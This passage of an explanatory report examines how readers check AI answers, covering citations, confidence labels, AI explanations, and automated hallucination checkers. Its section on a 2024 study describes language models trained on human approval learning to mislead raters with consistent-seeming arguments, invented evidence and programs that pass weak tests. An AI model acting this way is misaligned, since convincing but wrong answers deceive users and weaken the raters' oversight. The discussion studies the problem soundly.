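Not remembering a sentence about a familiar problem was thus strong evidence that it was new, but remembering a sentence was only weak evidence that it was the participant's own. By this reasoning, Kara Swisher's certainty that a quotation wasn't hers was better evidence than a feeling that it was hers would have been.

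The advantage probably fades with time. If an author recognised only 65% of their own lines after several years, and falsely remembered new ones as often as these participants did, the ratio for not remembering a line would fall from 25 to 61 ÷ 35, or about 1.7. People may remember their personal notes better than sentences they wrote for money about problems a researcher had chosen. But a writer who often returns to the same subjects may have more false memories, because many lines on those subjects will seem familiar.

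*The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise* found something similar in an experiment on experts' visual memory. Experts were more likely to think they had already seen a logo during the experiment if it came from their own field, whether or not they had. Their memory for these logos was as strong as for others, but they couldn't tell whether a logo was familiar from the experiment or from before it. When the photographs were new to them, they remembered those from their own field better. The beekeeper has read and thought a great deal about winter, so "winter is won in September" could seem familiar to her for reasons unrelated to her notes.

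Notes that contain AI text add another problem. Suppose the beekeeper asks a chatbot how to prepare hives for winter, rewrites one of its suggestions in her own words and saves it. A year later, her software retrieves the note and presents the method as her own recommendation. Searching her notes will confirm the answer, but the idea came from the chatbot and she may never have tried it. After only a week, participants in *The AI Memory Gap* were worst at remembering the source of AI ideas they had put into their own words, so it would help her to record where such a suggestion came from when she saves it.

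## Raters who do not know the source, and models trained on their approval

Authors can misremember their notes, but most people who check AI answers never knew the source. If Marta reads an answer drawn from the beekeeper's notes and doesn't open them, she has to rely on cues such as whether the answer cites a note, how confident it sounds and whether another AI program agrees with it. Experiments suggest that these cues change how much people trust an answer more than they help people find its errors. The raters whose judgements developers use to train models may know no more about the source than Marta does, so the errors they miss can affect later models.

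### Do citations lead readers to check?

A citation could prompt readers to check an answer or persuade them that they needn't. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five per answer. For part of the sample, the researchers replaced the relevant links with links from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when the links were random, though random links raised it less than relevant ones.

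Participants could see a link's address by moving the cursor over its number, and the researchers counted this as checking. Even so, participants checked only about 10% of the answers with citations (193 of 1,976). Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, either because of what they saw or because they already had doubts. When participants looked at random links, they rated the answer about the same as answers with no citations (7.6 against 7.7), so a glance may be enough to undo the effect of a bad citation.

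In Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), 4,927 Americans read answers from Google's AI search. Broken or invented links raised their trust as much as valid ones did.

People asked to judge an answer's accuracy may not open its sources either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students this task with nine AI assistants. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Some students may have already known the answers, since one question was why leaves change colour in autumn. A group of 12 is also too small for precise rates.

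Domain experts can be just as trusting. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected that a submission contained a fake one.

Yet most people say they check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users in *When Should I Trust This?*, and only 39 said they never verified an answer. This fits the low checking rates in the experiments, because someone who checks only now and then leaves most answers unchecked. In Ding and colleagues' study, 42% of the people who saw citations looked at one or more.

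### A confident tone

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw a screenshot of one answer, right or wrong, about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong answers read much like the right ones. One advised watering the plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight, and another gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants rated accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5, giving right answers an average of 3.78 and wrong answers an average of 3.63.

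Most participants also saw a label showing the chatbot's confidence, such as "85%" or "low confidence", which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was right. Answers labelled high-confidence scored 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence scored 3.62. This uninformative label changed the ratings as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer did. Participants did care about accuracy, since their trust fell by about 1.4 points when the researchers revealed that an answer was wrong, but they seem to have been unable to tell beforehand.

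People also disagree about what such a label means. One person told the researchers that a confident chatbot had presumably already verified its answer, so they "wouldn't need to do that". Others took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, or the share of the answer that came from the source.

Li and Aral found that colouring text by the AI's certainty lowered trust. Both of their versions marked some text as uncertain, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that a high-confidence label raises ratings.

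Friendliness may mislead readers too. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot, specifically when it was wrong. Some had fact-checking tools but didn't check its answers, and others checked by asking the same chatbot again.

The effect of fluency on trust is harder to assess. The right and wrong answers in the experiment by Warren and colleagues were about equally well written, so the ratings show only that good writing can't help a reader tell them apart.

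### Help from another AI

A reader could instead ask a second AI program to check the answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and made them as misleading as they could. The workers judged 59% of the claims correctly with no help, 73% with ten passages from Wikipedia, and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT. They took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation.

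The explanation looked like the better choice only when the researchers pooled the claims ChatGPT had judged correctly with those it had got wrong. The table shows the workers' accuracy on each group.

| Help | ChatGPT's explanation right | ChatGPT's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
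| One explanation for the claim and one against | 73% | 56% |

The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people with no help. But workers who read a wrong explanation did worse than those with no help, and worse than chance. They commonly accepted it because it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the subject. Workers who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. Showing workers arguments for both sides made them less likely to accept a false one, but when the single explanation was right, they were less accurate than workers who saw only that explanation.

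The figures also allow a rough estimate of when an AI explanation is worth having. If the AI is right about a share *a* of the claims, the reader's expected accuracy is

- with explanations: 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a)
- with passages: 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

The two are equal when *a* is about 0.70. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims in 2023, and a current model would surely do better, so explanations would probably improve a reader's average accuracy. But the reader would still tend to accept wrong explanations.

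Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar pattern with answers drawn from documents. In their study, 162 lay readers each checked 15 answers about details in three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI explanation. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, so this was a harsh test of AI help.

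The three groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but they made different mistakes. The third group accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were correct. If *d* is the detection rate, then

accuracy − share of answers accepted = 0.3(2d − 1)

which makes it possible to work out the detection and false alarm rates in the table.

| Help | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Seconds per answer |
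|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% | 25 |

Readers given the AI explanation were the fastest and felt as sure of their judgements as the others, but they caught only about half as many errors as readers given the passages. An AI that looks for faults can instead help people catch more errors. GPT-4's suggestions did this for the freelancers in *STORYSUMM*, but also led them to raise more false alarms.

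### When a missed error earns a reward

Developers also use people's ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The method works well if raters can tell good answers from bad ones.

Suppose a model can answer a question about the beekeeper's roofing felt in two ways:

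- Answer A: "Felt may have helped hive 1, but the winter was mild."
- Answer B: "Felt brought hive 1 through the winter."

Each answer scores 1 if the rater approves it and 0 otherwise. The beekeeper, with her note open, would approve A and reject B, so training would favour A. A rater without the note might find both answers sensible and approve both. The distorted answer B would then score the same as the faithful answer A, so training would not discourage the distortion.

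The rater may even prefer B because it sounds more definite. On average, A earns 1 − f and B earns 1 − d, where *f* is the chance that the rater wrongly rejects A and *d* is the chance that the rater catches the error in B. The advantage of the correct answer is therefore

(1 − f) − (1 − d) = d − f

If a rater rejects A 30% of the time for being vague and B 15% of the time, B's rejection rate minus A's is −0.15, and training pushes the model towards the distortion. If the beekeeper catches the error 90% of the time and wrongly rejects A 5% of the time, the difference is 0.85 in favour of A.

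Training models on raters' approval should remove the errors that raters notice and leave the ones they miss. That could be one reason errors by newer models were harder to catch in *STORYSUMM*, though nobody has shown this.

### An experiment from 2024 and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now long out of date. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen the right answer, out of two, to a question about a passage. They could open the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words), and at an ordinary pace they could read only about a fifth of it in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

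After the models were trained, raters approved more of their answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in the programming task. Less effort by the raters doesn't explain the change, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

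The wrong answers had become harder to reject. Before training, some arguments for a wrong answer contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Faulty programs more often passed the few simple tests the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of predicted human approval, the models improved and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

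In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the set-up had produced much of this effect. During training for the reading task, the model answering the questions received only a short part of each passage, and in about 87% of cases that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings didn't receive the passage at all. The answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

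The critics repeated one of the three versions with a newer model and full passages. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original model's had stayed at about 50%. They didn't repeat the part with human raters, so it is unknown whether people would have approved more of the new model's wrong answers. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluation often has the same limits.

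The criticism makes the original figures a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. But they still show that a model rewarded by a judge without the source became more convincing and no more accurate. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in commercial systems. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability, so neither study shows how much better experts or authors would have done.

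### Software that compares claims with their sources

Software can compare an answer with its source without tiring or skipping citations. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a two-stage system on answers in which people had already marked the unsupported passages. The first stage decides whether an answer contains any hallucination. The second splits each suspect answer into single claims, has a language model estimate the probability that the source supports each one, and flags those below 50%.

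The first stage caught 740 of the 943 faulty answers (78%) and wrongly flagged 176 of the 1,757 sound ones (10%). In the second stage, among the claims that the researchers could match to the human markings, the software caught 1,035 of 1,206 unsupported claims (86%), a higher rate than most of the human readers described so far achieved. But it also flagged 1,549 of 5,715 supported claims (27%), so three in five of its flags were wrong. That share would be higher if errors were rarer.

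Some of those false alarms could be real errors that the human annotators missed, but another AI judge can't determine whether they are. Mulakkayala and colleagues had the software rewrite the unsupported claims in 916 answers, then asked three language models whether the results still contained hallucinations. One found them in 65.2% of the answers and another in 97.7%. Agreement between pairs of judges, corrected for chance (kappa), ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. When people had marked an original answer as free of hallucinations, the three judges agreed only 26%, 22% and 2% of the time.

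All three judges ranked the repair methods in the same order. Deleting every flagged claim left the fewest hallucinations but removed more than a third of the text. A reader who relied on such scores might therefore choose software that replaces distortions with omissions. The repairs also changed 83.5% of the suspect answers that people had marked as clean.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports a similar disagreement about 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a tool that answers questions using Reddit posts. One program flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and another flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both. Both programs found the highest rate among claims about finance, so automatic checks may be better at comparing subjects or systems than at measuring their error rates.

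Small distortions are especially hard to catch. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that software that judges whole sentences can miss one wrong name, date or quantity because everything else matches. A false claim can also seem supported because it shares keywords with the source. Their method checks each name and number separately, then removes the best piece of evidence and tests whether the remaining evidence still supports the claim. With one older model, it gave a faulty item a higher risk score than a sound one 87.89% of the time.

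The merged claim about hive 2 would be a good test for such software, because "hive 2" and "fondant" both appear in the beekeeper's notes and only the combination is wrong. The checkers in these papers were mostly older, fairly small models, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

The syrup recipe and the claim about small colonies would pass even a perfect comparison with her notes, although one is wrong and the other is out of date. Checking only the answer's claims would also miss that the answer left out the wet felt. Software can do much of the comparison that a trained checker does, but it can't replace an author's knowledge of things that aren't in the notes.

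### Lay readers with the source open

Time and access to the source may replace much of what a knowledgeable reader contributes. If so, a patient stranger with the notes could check an answer at least as well as an expert working from memory. The stranger would have a good chance of finding that the fondant went to hive 3, while the beekeeper might never think to look.

The reading task that Wen and colleagues used offers some support. Panels of three to five people, who presumably hadn't written the passages, decided its correct answers with no time limit. Researchers thus treated careful readers with the source as the standard of correctness, while single readers with three minutes approved more than 40% of the wrong answers even before the model's training. The extra time can't explain the whole difference, because a panel also has more chances than one person to notice an error.

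The lay readers in the study by Irons and colleagues caught about 74% of the errors with the whole article open. The 20 doctors who checked replies to fictitious patients had to rely mainly on their medical knowledge, and they caught only a third of the faulty drafts. The comparison favors the lay readers because their articles were written for the general public and some of the errors were easy to find, such as an answer that put a Scottish study in Alberta. The lay readers also knew that finding errors was their only task, and the researchers left out cases where participants hadn't used the material provided.

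Readers with access to a source may still misunderstand it. Readers in that study were less accurate on answers that summarised several points than on simple facts. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, workers given passages and an explanation sometimes made mistakes because they misread the evidence. Across all the groups, workers who took longer were hardly more accurate (a correlation of about 0.1). A lay reader might need a lot of background knowledge to check an answer against a medical record or a physics paper.

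None of these experiments tested lay readers with the source and experts without it on the same errors. If the notes are short and plain, a lay reader who has them has a good chance of catching more errors than an expert who doesn't, at least among errors that can be checked against the notes. At 46 seconds per claim, the speed of the readers who had the whole article, checking the eight claims about the beekeeper's winter would take about six minutes.
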